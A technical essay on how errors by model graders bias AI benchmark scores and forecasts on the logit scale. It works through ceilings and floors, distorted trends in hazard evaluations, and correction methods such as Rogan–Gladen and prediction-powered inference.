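In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer Mythos Preview's gain over the older one is 1.25 logits. If one verdict on each version were wrong, the true gain could be from 0.41 to 2.23 logits. Even with perfect verdicts, chance differences between runs give the gain a standard error of 0.94 logits.

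## How misgrading sets a ceiling and a floor on the logit scale

Chance matters much less on a test with many more answers than the ten runs of AISI's simulated network attack, but the grader's errors bias the score just as much. The size of that bias depends on the true pass rate, the grader's two error rates and the scale on which a forecaster plots the result.

### From the true to the observed pass rate

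A share θ of the answers are correct, and the grader passes 1 − a of those. The remaining 1 − θ are wrong, and the grader passes b of them. Adding the two groups gives the average observed pass rate:

p = (1 − a)θ + b(1 − θ) = b + (1 − a − b)θ

Epidemiologists have long used this equation to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test, usually citing Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model graders.

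The grader passes a share b of answers when every answer is wrong (θ = 0) and a share 1 − a when every answer is correct (θ = 1). These shares are the floor and ceiling on the average observed pass rate. With a = 3 percent and b = 2 percent, the floor is 2 percent and the ceiling is 97 percent.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example where the floor matters. In a study in East Africa, 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12 tested positive. The test's estimated false-positive rate was 3.1 percent, so about seven of the 225 would have tested positive even if nobody had been infected.

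Careless grading mistakes don't generally average out the way a thermometer's random errors do, because a grader can only fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one, so it can err in only one direction on any given answer. Suppose a grader gets 2 percent of verdicts wrong at random, whatever the answer. If 98 of 100 answers are correct, it wrongly fails 1.96 of them on average and wrongly passes 0.04 of the other two. The average score is then 96.08, even though the grader is neither strict nor lenient.

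Lee and colleagues show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate θ is below b / (a + b) and too low when θ is above it. In their illustration, the grader fails 10 percent of correct answers (a) and passes 30 percent of wrong ones (b), so the crossover is at 75 percent. With a = 3 percent and b = 2 percent, it is at 40 percent. A model with a true rate of 40 percent then gets the right score on average, and every other model's average score is 5 percent closer to the crossover than its true rate is. For example, a model with a true rate of 98 percent has an average observed rate of 95.1 percent, which is 55.1 points above the crossover instead of 58.

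The false-fail rate can come from occasional slips on any item or from consistent errors on a few. If the grader fails 3 percent of correct answers at random, a perfect model's score on 100 items will vary around 97 from run to run. If three items have wrong reference answers and the grader makes no other mistakes, the perfect model will score exactly 97 every time. An evaluator might take that agreement between runs as a sign that the score is accurate.

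Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, estimated a separate floor and ceiling for each of 19,164 multiple-choice items, using answers from 114 models. The ceiling, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the reference answer, was above 99.9 percent for 12,357 items and below 0.1 percent for 151. A very low ceiling may mean that the reference answer is wrong, but the item could also be ambiguous or too hard for even the best models.

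The ceiling limits a model's average score, so a single result can exceed it by luck. With a = 3 percent, a perfect model has about a one in five chance of scoring 99 or 100 on a 100-item test. Such luck is much less likely on longer tests, so a very high score on one is evidence of a low false-fail rate. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed two of SRE-Bench's 262 challenges. If the scoring had wrongly failed 3 percent of solved challenges, a perfect model would have lost about eight on average, and two or fewer only about one time in 70.

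### The effect on the logit

The logit can be written as ln p − ln(1 − p). Its slope shows how far it moves when the pass rate changes slightly:

slope = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p))

The logit's slope is 4 at 50 percent, 21 at 95 percent and 101 at 99 percent, so an error of 0.1 percentage points moves the logit by 0.004 at 50 percent and by about 0.1 at 99 percent.

For larger errors, multiplying the error by the slope gives the wrong answer because the slope changes along the way. At a true rate of 98 percent, the slope is 51, so this method estimates that an error of 2.9 points lowers the logit by 1.48. The actual drop is 0.93, because the slope has fallen to 21 by the time the observed rate reaches 95.1 percent. The values in the table are therefore based on the logits of the true and observed rates, with a = 3 percent and b = 2 percent, and errors were calculated before rounding.

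| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | True logit | Observed logit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | −∞ | −3.89 | – |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | −6.91 | −3.84 | +3.06 |
| 1% | 3.0% | −4.60 | −3.49 | +1.10 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 87.5% | 2.20 | 1.95 | −0.25 |
| 95% | 92.3% | 2.94 | 2.48 | −0.47 |
| 98% | 95.1% | 3.89 | 2.97 | −0.93 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 4.60 | 3.19 | −1.40 |
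| 99.9% | 96.9% | 6.91 | 3.44 | −3.46 |
| 100% | 97.0% | ∞ | 3.48 | – |

Raising the true pass rate from 98 to 99.9 percent cuts failures from 20 per thousand answers to one. This is a gain of 3.01 logits on the true scale but only 0.48 on the observed scale. At 99.9 percent, about 97 percent of the fail verdicts are mistakes, so the observed score depends almost entirely on the grader's false-fail rate.

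At the bottom of the scale, a model that solves 1 percent of the questions appears to solve 3 percent. This matters for a new hazard test because evaluators want to notice the first real successes. If the model's predecessor solved 0.1 percent, the true success rate has risen tenfold, but the graded rate rises only from 2.1 to 3.0 percent.

In logits, the ceiling is ln((1 − a) / a) and the floor is ln(b / (1 − b)), where a is the false-fail rate and b is the false-pass rate. Halving the false-fail rate raises the ceiling by only about 0.7 logits. Cutting it from 3 to 1.5 percent, for example, would move the ceiling from 3.48 to 4.18, still below the true logit of a model that is right 99 percent of the time.

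Error rates of 3 and 2 percent may be too low for long biology answers. GPT-4.1's average grading error on RAND's biology answers was 12 percent of the scale. If its false-fail rate were 10 percent, the ceiling would be 2.20 logits. A perfect model would then appear no better than a model with a true pass rate of 90 percent that was graded without error.

Forecasters often use curves that leave out this ceiling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, and Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, though they acknowledge that errors in a benchmark could make scores level off sooner. With only one benchmark, their measure of capability is the logit of the score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent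 Capabilities* (2025) uses curves of the same shape to forecast scores on three benchmarks, including Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks.

A forecaster can instead estimate the ceiling from the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used the best scores from 2020 to 2025 to estimate ceilings of 94 percent on MMLU and 92 percent on GPQA Diamond. Both tests are multiple-choice, so misread free-form answers don't explain these ceilings. They could reflect wrong answer keys, very hard questions or the shape of the fitted curve. Such estimates need caution, because the estimated ceiling for HumanEval, a coding test, was 104 percent, and a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent.

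Scores from the middle of the scale contain little information about the ceiling. *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses* (Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya, 2016) explains that the S-shaped curve is almost straight between 10 and 90 percent. Misgrading tilts and shifts it slightly there, and an ordinary curve with a different slope can fit the scores nearly as well as one that accounts for misgrading. A forecaster with few scores outside that range would struggle to tell a ceiling from slower progress.

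### Why more questions don't remove the bias

Multiplying the standard error of the pass rate, √(p(1 − p) / n), by the slope gives the approximate sampling error of the logit:

standard error = 1 / √(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of items and p is the observed rate. For a true rate of 98 percent and the same grader, p is 95.1 percent:

| Items | Bias in logits | Standard error | Typical 95% confidence interval |
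|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.93 | 0.46 | 2.06 to 3.87 |
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.15 | 2.68 to 3.25 |
| 10,000 | −0.93 | 0.05 | 2.87 to 3.06 |

The true logit is 3.89, which is just outside even the widest of these intervals. With 10,000 items, the evaluator would be confident that the model fails between 4.5 and 5.3 percent of the questions, when it actually fails 2 percent.

Misgrading also makes the result look more precise than it is. With 100 items, the grader's mistakes move a true score of 98 percent to 95.1 percent. The logit is less sensitive to changes in the score there, so its standard error drops from 0.71 to 0.46. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that ignoring a model grader's errors leads to incorrect variance estimates as well as biased scores.

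The number of items at which the bias equals one standard error depends on the true pass rate. It is about 25 at a pass rate of 98 percent, about 145 at 90 percent, and about 10,000 at 50 percent. Most hazard tests have tens or hundreds of questions, so sampling error is the greater concern in the middle of the scale and grader error near the ends.

The formula for sampling error assumes that the items are independent, which is often untrue. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three questions on it wrong. *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables with applications* (Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler, 2016) uses a model in which correlation multiplies the variance of a group's pass rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With groups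 of three and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 40 percent larger and the standard error 18 percent larger. Adding more protocols still reduces this error, but not the grader's bias.

Comparisons between AI systems have a similar limit if the grader favours some systems over others. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that the resulting error variance is inversely proportional to the number of graders and doesn't depend on the number of questions. Adding graders helps, provided they don't all favour the same systems.

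### Scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent

The usual way to get a finite logit from a perfect score is to add half an item to both the passes and the failures. For x passes out of n items:

adjusted logit = ln((x + 0.5) / (n − x + 0.5))

A score of 100 out of 100 then gives a logit of 5.30, and 99 out of 100 gives 4.19. One wrong verdict on a perfect set of answers therefore lowers the logit by 1.11, about twice as much as a second wrong verdict, which lowers it to 3.67. With a = 3 percent, a perfect model would get all 100 passes only about 5 percent of the time.

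The adjustment also corrects a bias that Bakbergenuly and colleagues describe. The logit gets steeper as the pass rate nears 0 or 100 percent, so at a high pass rate a lucky result raises it more than an equally unlucky result lowers it. Unadjusted logits are therefore slightly too extreme on average. For a pass rate of 90 percent on 100 items, the bias is about 0.04 logits, and adding half an item removes nearly all of it. The adjustment doesn't correct misgrading, which pulls the logit in the opposite direction by much more.

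After the adjustment, the logit of a perfect score on n items is ln(2n + 1), so it depends only on the length of the test. A score of 1,000 out of 1,000 gives 7.60. Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on AISI's six longest cyber tasks gives only 2.56 if each task counts once, while a model that passes 98 of 100 items gets 3.67. A forecaster who plotted the last two results together would mistake a difference in test length for a difference in skill.

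The choice of half an item also affects the result. Adding a whole item to each side would give 4.62 for 100 out of 100, and adding a tenth of an item would give 6.91. All three versions give 0 for 50 out of 100, so the choice matters only for scores near 0 or 100.

A score of 0 out of 100 gives a logit of −5.30, and a single pass raises it to −4.19. With b = 2 percent, a model that gets every question wrong would receive at least one pass about 87 percent of the time. An evaluator should therefore have an expert check the first few passes on a hard test before treating them as early signs of a dangerous capability.

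### Other scales

Other transformations that stretch the ends without limit have the same problem as the logit. These include the probit, which converts a pass rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and the complementary log-log, ln(−ln(1 − p)), which treats the two ends differently and stretches the top less than the logit does. The arcsine transformation, 2 arcsin √p, has finite values at 0 and 100 percent.

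For each scale, the table shows how much of the difference between true pass rates of 98 and 99.9 percent remains after grading, again with a = 3 percent and b = 2 percent.

| Scale | True difference | Observed difference | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.90 | 1.81 | 95% |
| Arcsine | 0.22 | 0.09 | 42% |
| Complementary log-log | 0.57 | 0.14 | 25% |
| Probit | 1.04 | 0.21 | 20% |
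| Logit | 3.01 | 0.48 | 16% |

The probit does only slightly better than the logit. The complementary log-log does somewhat better at the top but nearly matches the logit near zero. On the complementary log-log scale, a true rate of 1 percent is −4.60, but the observed value is −3.51. The arcsine is gentler because its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 10 at 99 percent, compared with 101 for the logit. But the arcsine has a fixed upper limit, which a straight trend line will eventually cross, as it would on a plain percentage chart.

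Analysts can also avoid infinite values by clipping, which means replacing any score above a chosen limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 99 percent, a perfect score becomes 4.60 logits, and with a limit of 99.9 percent it becomes 6.91. Clipping at either limit doesn't change an observed score of 97 percent, so the grader's ceiling stays where it was. A limit below that ceiling, such as 95 percent, would give every model that scores above it the same value, hiding both the bias and any real differences between those models.

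Ho and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve directly to the percentages, which reduces the influence of extreme scores. If a model scores 97 percent where the curve predicts 99.9, the miss is 2.9 points rather than 3.4 logits. But the curve still approaches 100 percent, so if the grader's ceiling is 97, this method will underestimate the strongest models' capability unless harder benchmarks correct the estimate.

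Researchers who study perception have a similar problem with lapses, trials when a participant isn't paying attention. On a task with two choices, someone who guesses on 5 percent of trials gets half of those right, so accuracy levels off at 97.5 percent. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes how researchers estimate the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve, so that a few lapses don't badly distort the results. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses a probit curve, which also needs a separate floor and ceiling.

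That study doesn't count every error on an easy trial as a lapse, because the participant may have misperceived the stimulus. Similarly, when a very capable model's answer is marked as failed, either the model or the grader may be wrong. An observed score of 97 percent could come from a perfect model whose grader wrongly fails 3 percent of correct answers, or from a model that gets 3 percent of the questions wrong and whose grader makes no errors. The true logit is infinite in the first case and 3.48 in the second.

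## What grader error does to trends and forecast dates

A forecaster usually has scores from several generations of models, but the trend in those scores doesn't necessarily resolve the uncertainty in a single score of 97 percent. Misgrading distorts scores near the ends of the scale more than scores in the middle, so it bends the trend as well as shifting it.

### Steady progress that appears to bend

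Suppose each generation of models gains exactly 1 logit, and the grader fails a = 3 percent of correct answers and passes b = 2 percent of wrong ones.

| True logit | True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Observed logit | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 2.6% | −3.61 | – |
| −4 | 1.8% | 3.7% | −3.26 | 0.35 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 6.5% | −2.67 | 0.59 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 13.3% | −1.87 | 0.79 |
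| −1 | 26.9% | 27.5% | −0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.5% | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 71.5% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 85.7% | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 92.5% | 2.51 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 3.01 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96.4% | 3.28 | 0.27 |

The models improve at a constant rate, but the observed gains grow until mid-scale and then shrink. A forecaster with only the first six models would report an acceleration, and one with only the last six would report a slowdown. The largest observed gain is only 0.95, because the floor and the ceiling are 95 percentage points apart.

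The false slowdown is probably the more dangerous mistake in a hazard forecast. Over the last two generations in the table, the true failure rate falls from 47 per thousand answers to 7, while the observed rate falls only from 75 to 36. A developer could conclude that the skill had levelled off just as the model was becoming reliable.

### How far the dates move

By the time the observed score reaches a threshold T, the true pass rate must on average be

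θ = (T − b) / (1 − a − b)

which is the misclassification equation rearranged. The difference between logit(θ) and logit(T) is the delay in logits. In this example it is also the delay in generations. The last column of the table assumes a new generation every six months.

| Threshold | Shift in generations | Shift in months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48 early | 2.9 early |
| 10% | 0.19 early | 1.1 early |
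| 36.4% | 0.01 early | Less than 0.1 early |
| 54% | 0.03 late | 0.2 late |
| 80% | 0.14 late | 0.8 late |
| 90% | 0.33 late | 2.0 late |
| 95% | 0.90 late | 5.4 late |
| 98% | Never reached on average | – |

The thresholds of 36.4 and 54 percent are OpenAI's expert baselines for TroubleshootingBench and the open-answer version of ProtocolQA. Grader errors of this size barely change the date on which a model matches either baseline. If the same grader also marks the experts' answers, with the same error rates, the date doesn't change at all, even near the top of the scale, because equal true pass rates produce equal observed ones. If models improved by only half a logit per generation, each delay in the table would last twice as many generations.

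A model can still cross a 98 percent threshold by luck. If the grader's mistakes are random, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one of three perfect models will score 98 or more on a 100-question test.

Forecasters often extend a trend line instead of waiting for the score to cross a threshold, and this produces different errors. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the observed logits of the four models, numbered 0 to 3. The line has a slope of 0.85 and reaches 99 percent at 2.4 generations after the latest model. The true pass rate reaches 99 percent at 1.6 generations, but the observed score never reaches it.

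A line through the four models from −5 to −2 has a slope of only 0.58 and predicts a score of 50 percent 3.4 generations after the latest model, when the true wait is two generations. The same grader therefore makes the first successes appear too early and the forecast date for 50 percent too late. A forecaster who noticed that the gains were growing and assumed they would keep growing at the latest pace would predict 50 percent about a quarter of a generation too early.

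Weighting points by their precision when fitting a line, as many analysts do, can make the problem worse. The precision of a logit is proportional to p(1 − p), so a model with a true rate of 98.2 percent and an observed rate of 95.3 percent gets about 2.5 times the weight it should.

On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, counting refusals as passes appears to move the date when an OpenAI model first exceeds the experts' consensus score of 80 percent earlier by about four months. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was below 80 percent but would score 83.33 percent if refusals counted as passes. Without that allowance, the first OpenAI model above 80 percent appears to be GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI put at 81.67 percent in April 2026. A forecaster who made no allowance for refusals would then see Astra fall to 63 percent in September.

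### When the grader changes between models

Changing the grader causes a sudden shift in a trend, whereas errors from a constant grader distort it gradually. For example, OpenAI noted that the earlier deep research model would score "around 3% lower for each language" under the stricter grader used in ChatGPT agent's multilingual test.

The note could mean three percentage points or 3 percent of the score. Near the top of the scale, the two readings are almost the same. A drop from 98 to 95 percent lowers the score by 0.95 logits, nearly one generation's gain in the example. At 50 percent, a drop of three points lowers it by 0.12 logits, and a drop of 3 percent of the score lowers it by 0.06.

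Such a step can hide the progress from one model generation to the next. Suppose a developer grades one model without error at 95.3 percent, then adopts a grader that scores three points too low. The next model has a true pass rate of 98.2 percent but scores 95.2, so it appears not to have improved.

Subtracting three points from all the older scores would not reliably repair the series, because an adjustment measured on one model could be badly wrong for a much stronger one. If the new, stricter grader avoids false passes that the old one made on 6 percent of wrong answers, a model with a true rate of 50 percent loses three points and one with a true rate of 98 percent loses about 0.1. If the new grader instead fails another 6 percent of correct answers, the first model still loses three points, but the second loses almost six.

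Running the older models again avoids this problem. When OpenAI replaced its capture-the-flag challenges, models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower on the new set, so it retested o3 and o4-mini to compare them with ChatGPT agent. In its report on Astra, OpenAI warns that scores on its safety evaluations are generally not comparable with those in earlier reports, because the graders, datasets and policies change. Nineteen days after release, it also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health test, because of a misconfiguration.

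SpaceXAI has published a much larger jump on DeepSearchQA, a test of multi-step web research. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gave Grok 4.5 a score of 38.4 percent in July 2026, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gave the same model 85.3 percent a month later, a difference of 2.23 logits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 40.7 to 84.8 percent at the same time, so the test or its scoring must have changed, but SpaceXAI doesn't explain how.

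A forecaster who took each Grok model's score from its own launch report would see a gain of 1.96 logits from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, which scored 81.6 percent. But when both scores come from the August report, Grok 4.6 is 0.27 logits worse.

### Open-answer protocol questions across developers

The open-answer version of ProtocolQA is the closest thing to a long public series of results on open-ended biology questions. OpenAI has described the questions and the expert baseline in the same terms since July 2025, but none of its descriptions names the grader, so outsiders can't check whether the grader stayed the same.

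OpenAI revised at least one score in the series. It originally gave o3, with web browsing and without its usual refusals, a score of 43 percent, just above the median expert's 42 percent. In July 2025, it lowered that score after further decontamination (removing results that a model could have obtained by finding the answers online). All the models it compared were then below the median expert. The revision may have been only a few hundredths of a logit, but a forecaster might already have recorded o3 as passing the median expert.

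OpenAI's models were below both expert baselines in December 2025, and below the consensus baseline of 54 percent in April 2026. Astra scored 41 percent in September. A forecaster who compared o3's original score with Astra's would find no progress in well over a year. That comparison is unreliable, however, because of Astra's refusals and the correction to o3's score.

SpaceXAI's scores on a test with the same name are far higher. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0 percent and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6 percent, which match 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108. SpaceXAI doesn't name its grader either. Its test asks the model to identify the most important mistake in a protocol, while OpenAI's asks how to fix the procedure, so a model that finds the mistake but proposes a poor fix might pass only SpaceXAI's version.

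Grok 4.5 is at least 1.74 logits above GPT-5.5 on these figures, a gap that grading errors alone are unlikely to explain. If both models had a true pass rate of 54 percent, SpaceXAI's grader would have to pass about 72 percent of wrong answers to produce a score of 87. If both had a true rate of 87 percent, OpenAI's grader would have to fail about 38 percent of correct answers to produce a score of 54. Question wording, web access, refusals and real differences in skill could all contribute to the gap.

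Few comparisons exist that would help separate these causes. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that developers' models rarely had scores on other developers' biology tests, apart from saturated public benchmarks. Even the two Grok scores are hard to interpret. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the open-answer score fell by 0.54 logits, while the score on a multiple-choice set of practical laboratory questions rose by 0.53. The fall amounts to eight questions, and chance alone could explain it.

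### Fitting a floor and a ceiling

Instead of assuming that scores run from 0 to 100 percent, a forecaster can estimate the ends of the scale along with the trend. The usual formula is the four-parameter logistic curve:

p(x) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the model's ability, or its release date if ability grows steadily. The curve has midpoint m, steepness k, floor c and ceiling d. In 1981, the test theorists Barton and Lord proposed a ceiling below 100 percent so that one careless mistake on an easy question would not drastically lower a strong student's estimated ability.

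If true pass rates follow an ordinary S-shaped curve and the grader's error rates are constant, observed pass rates follow the four-parameter curve exactly, with floor c = b and ceiling d = 1 − a. In practice, lucky guesses also raise the fitted floor, and broken tasks and wrong reference answers also lower the fitted ceiling.

Scores near the top contain too little information to estimate all four parameters. The table compares the observed scores of the last four models in the example with a straight line in logits that has no ceiling and half the true rate of progress.

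| True logit | Ceiling of 97%, gain of 1 logit | No ceiling, gain of 0.5 logits | Standard error with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.7% | 87.0% | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 92.5% | 91.7% | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 95.3% | 94.8% | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 96.4% | 96.7% | 1.9 points |

The two explanations never differ by more than 1.3 points, well within the sampling error of a 100-question test, but they lead to very different forecasts. The straight line predicts a score of 99 percent in 2.4 generations, whereas the latest model's true pass rate is already 99.3 percent.

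A much longer test, with well over 2,000 questions for each model, could usually show that the observed gains are shrinking, but not why. A perfect grader would give exactly the same scores if the models' true gains had shrunk to 0.72, 0.50 and 0.27 logits. The next score might not help either, because the low ceiling and another halving of the true gains both predict 96.8 percent. Only a score clearly above 97 percent would rule out the low ceiling.

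Small differences in the assumed ceiling can greatly change the estimate of a high-scoring model's true logit. If the floor is 2 percent and a model scores 96 percent, its true logit is 3.85 with a ceiling of 98 percent and 4.54 with a ceiling of 97 percent. An uncertainty of one percentage point in the ceiling therefore makes the model's true logit uncertain by 0.69.

Adding mid-scale scores makes the fit look much better determined, but this relies on assuming that progress was steady. The scores show how fast the earlier models improved, and if progress continued at that rate, any later bend must come from the ceiling. However, whether progress has slowed is often what the forecaster is trying to find out.

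It helps to use ability on other tests for x instead of the release date, measured for example with the index that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed. If models keep improving on those tests while one score stays at 96 percent, a ceiling on that test becomes more likely. The evidence is weaker when the other tests measure different skills, since a model can improve at programming without getting better at laboratory work. The same ambiguity applies to low scores, where a run of results between 2 and 4 percent could reflect a grader's false passes or a few real successes.

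### Errors that differ between models

So far, the grader's error rates have been the same for every model, so its errors can shrink the differences between models but not reverse their average order. If the error rates depend on the model, the order can change. Suppose an older model has a true pass rate of 97 percent and a newer one 98 percent. The grader passes 2 percent of wrong answers from both, but fails 1 percent of the older model's correct answers and 3 percent of the newer model's. The older model then scores 96.1 percent and the newer one 95.1 percent, so a true gain of 0.42 logits appears as a loss of 0.24.

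If the true rates were 50 and 60 percent, the same error rates would give scores of 50.5 and 59.0 percent, and the order would not change. When true pass rates are near 100 percent, the order reverses if the better model's false-fail rate is higher by more than the gap in true pass rates, which may be less than a point between successive models.

Newer models may well have higher false-fail rates, because they are more likely to use valid methods that the rubric omits or, as ChatGPT agent may have done on SimpleQA, to find facts that contradict it. If the false-fail rate rises with each generation, steady progress can look like a decline. For example, if the grader fails 3, 4, 5 and 6 percent of the correct answers from the models with true logits of 3, 4, 5 and 6, respectively, their scores are 92.5, 94.3, 94.4 and 93.8 percent.

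At low scores, false passes matter more. A lenient grader may give newer models credit for longer and more fluent answers. If the false-pass rate rises from 2 to 5 percent while the true pass rate stays at 10 percent and the false-fail rate at 3 percent, the observed score rises from 11.5 to 14.2 percent. A forecaster would record a gain of 0.24 logits, about a quarter of a generation, although the models had not improved.

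## Estimating grader error and correcting for it

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can calculate the true pass rate from the observed one with a simple formula. Measuring those error rates precisely enough is much harder, especially for pass rates near 100%, where an error of one percentage point in the estimated false-fail rate can shift a model's result by three-quarters of a logit.

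### Inverting the equation

The observed pass rate is p = b + (1 − a − b)θ. Solving for the true pass rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p − b) / (1 − a − b)

The formula subtracts the share of answers the grader would pass if all of them were wrong, then rescales the remainder to the full range. It works only if a + b is less than 1, which means the grader is more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one.

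The table applies the formula to an observed pass rate of 95.1 percent with b = 2 percent.

| Assumed false-fail rate (a) | Corrected pass rate | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.0% | 3.47 |
| 3% | 98.0% | 3.89 |
| 4% | 99.0% | 4.64 |
| 5% | 100.1% | – |

A pass rate of 100.1 percent is impossible, so either the assumed false-fail rate is too high or the model scored above its average by luck. If 95.1 percent is its average score, the false-fail rate can't exceed 4.9 percent.

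The false-pass rate b hardly matters here because so few answers are wrong. With a = 3 percent, raising b from 0 to 10 percent lowers the corrected score only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent.

### How many answers experts must check

Evaluators rarely know a and b, so they estimate them from a calibration set of answers that both the grader and trusted experts have scored. The corrected score then depends on n test answers, m₁ calibration answers that the experts consider correct, and m₀ that they consider wrong.

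A small change in p changes the estimate by 1/(1 − a − b) times as much. For a small change in a, the multiplier is θ/(1 − a − b), and for b it is −(1 − θ)/(1 − a − b). Each of the three rates is a proportion x with variance x(1 − x) divided by its sample size. Squaring the multipliers and adding the three parts gives the approximate variance of the corrected score:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀] / (1 − a − b)²

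With 100 test answers and 200 calibration answers, half correct and half wrong, the standard error in the example is 2.9 points. Taken alone, the test answers would contribute 2.3 points, uncertainty about a would contribute 1.8, and uncertainty about b would contribute 0.03.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues use an interval that adds about two passes and two failures to the test results, and one pass and one failure to each calibration group. In this example, their 95 percent interval runs from about 91 to 100 percent, or from 2.3 to infinity in logits.

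More test answers would not help much, because the uncertainty about a would remain. To know a 3 percent false-fail rate to within half a point (one standard error), the evaluator needs this many correct answers:

m₁ = 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.005² ≈ 1,160

Even then, with unlimited test answers, the 95 percent interval for the corrected score would run from about 97 to 99 percent, a range of 1.1 logits.

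Experts would need about 184 hours to check 1,160 answers at the pace reported in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), where 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of research papers, or about nine and a half minutes each. Long laboratory plans would take much longer. The answers would also have to come from many different questions. If they came from only 100 questions, and the grader's errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only as much information as about 370 independent answers.

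The evaluator can reach the same precision with fewer calibration answers by choosing a better ratio of correct to wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each, then using the results to divide the rest. In this example, their rule gives about 24 correct answers for every wrong one. Splitting 200 calibration answers in that ratio, instead of evenly, lowers the standard error from 2.9 to 2.6 points.

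Correcting a score can also make it less accurate, as the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showed in a 2003 analysis cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty from the calibration set. With 100 answers in each of the three groups, it reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 3.6 to 2.9 points when the true rate is 98 percent. It increases the error from 5.0 to 5.4 points when the true rate is 50 percent, because there was almost no bias to remove.

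### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the score without estimating a and b. Experts grade a random sample of the model's answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the experts' and the grader's scores to the grader's score on the other answers. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023:

corrected score = grader's pass rate on the test + (experts' pass rate − grader's pass rate on the sample)

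For example, a grader passes 951 of 1,000 answers. On a further 200 answers from the same model, the grader passes 190 and the experts pass 196. The experts' pass rate is three percentage points higher, so the corrected score rises from 95.1 to 98.1 percent.

A later version, called PPI++, starts from the experts' pass rate and gives the grader's scores an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected score = experts' pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on the test − grader's pass rate on the sample)

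Setting the weight λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 leaves out the grader's scores. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, so a poor grader has little influence.

The table shows approximate standard errors for 1,000 answers scored only by the grader and 200 scored by both the grader and experts. They come from the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues, with a = 3 percent and b = 2 percent. The figures for 98 percent are rougher because the experts' sample would contain only about four wrong answers.

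| Method | True pass rate 50% | True pass rate 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 grades alone | 3.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |

When the pass rate is near the middle of the scale, adding 1,000 model grades to 200 expert grades makes the estimate much more precise. At a pass rate of 98 percent, Rogan–Gladen or ordinary prediction-powered inference would give a less precise estimate than the expert grades alone. Most of the model grader's fail verdicts at that rate are mistakes, so its scores add more noise than information.

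Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which their correction beats spending the same effort on expert grades alone. Even with unlimited test answers, this grader would meet the condition only for true pass rates between about 2 and 97 percent, so the correction loses its advantage near 0 and 100 percent, where the bias in logits is largest. None of the seven model graders they tested on people's votes between chatbot answers met the condition, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

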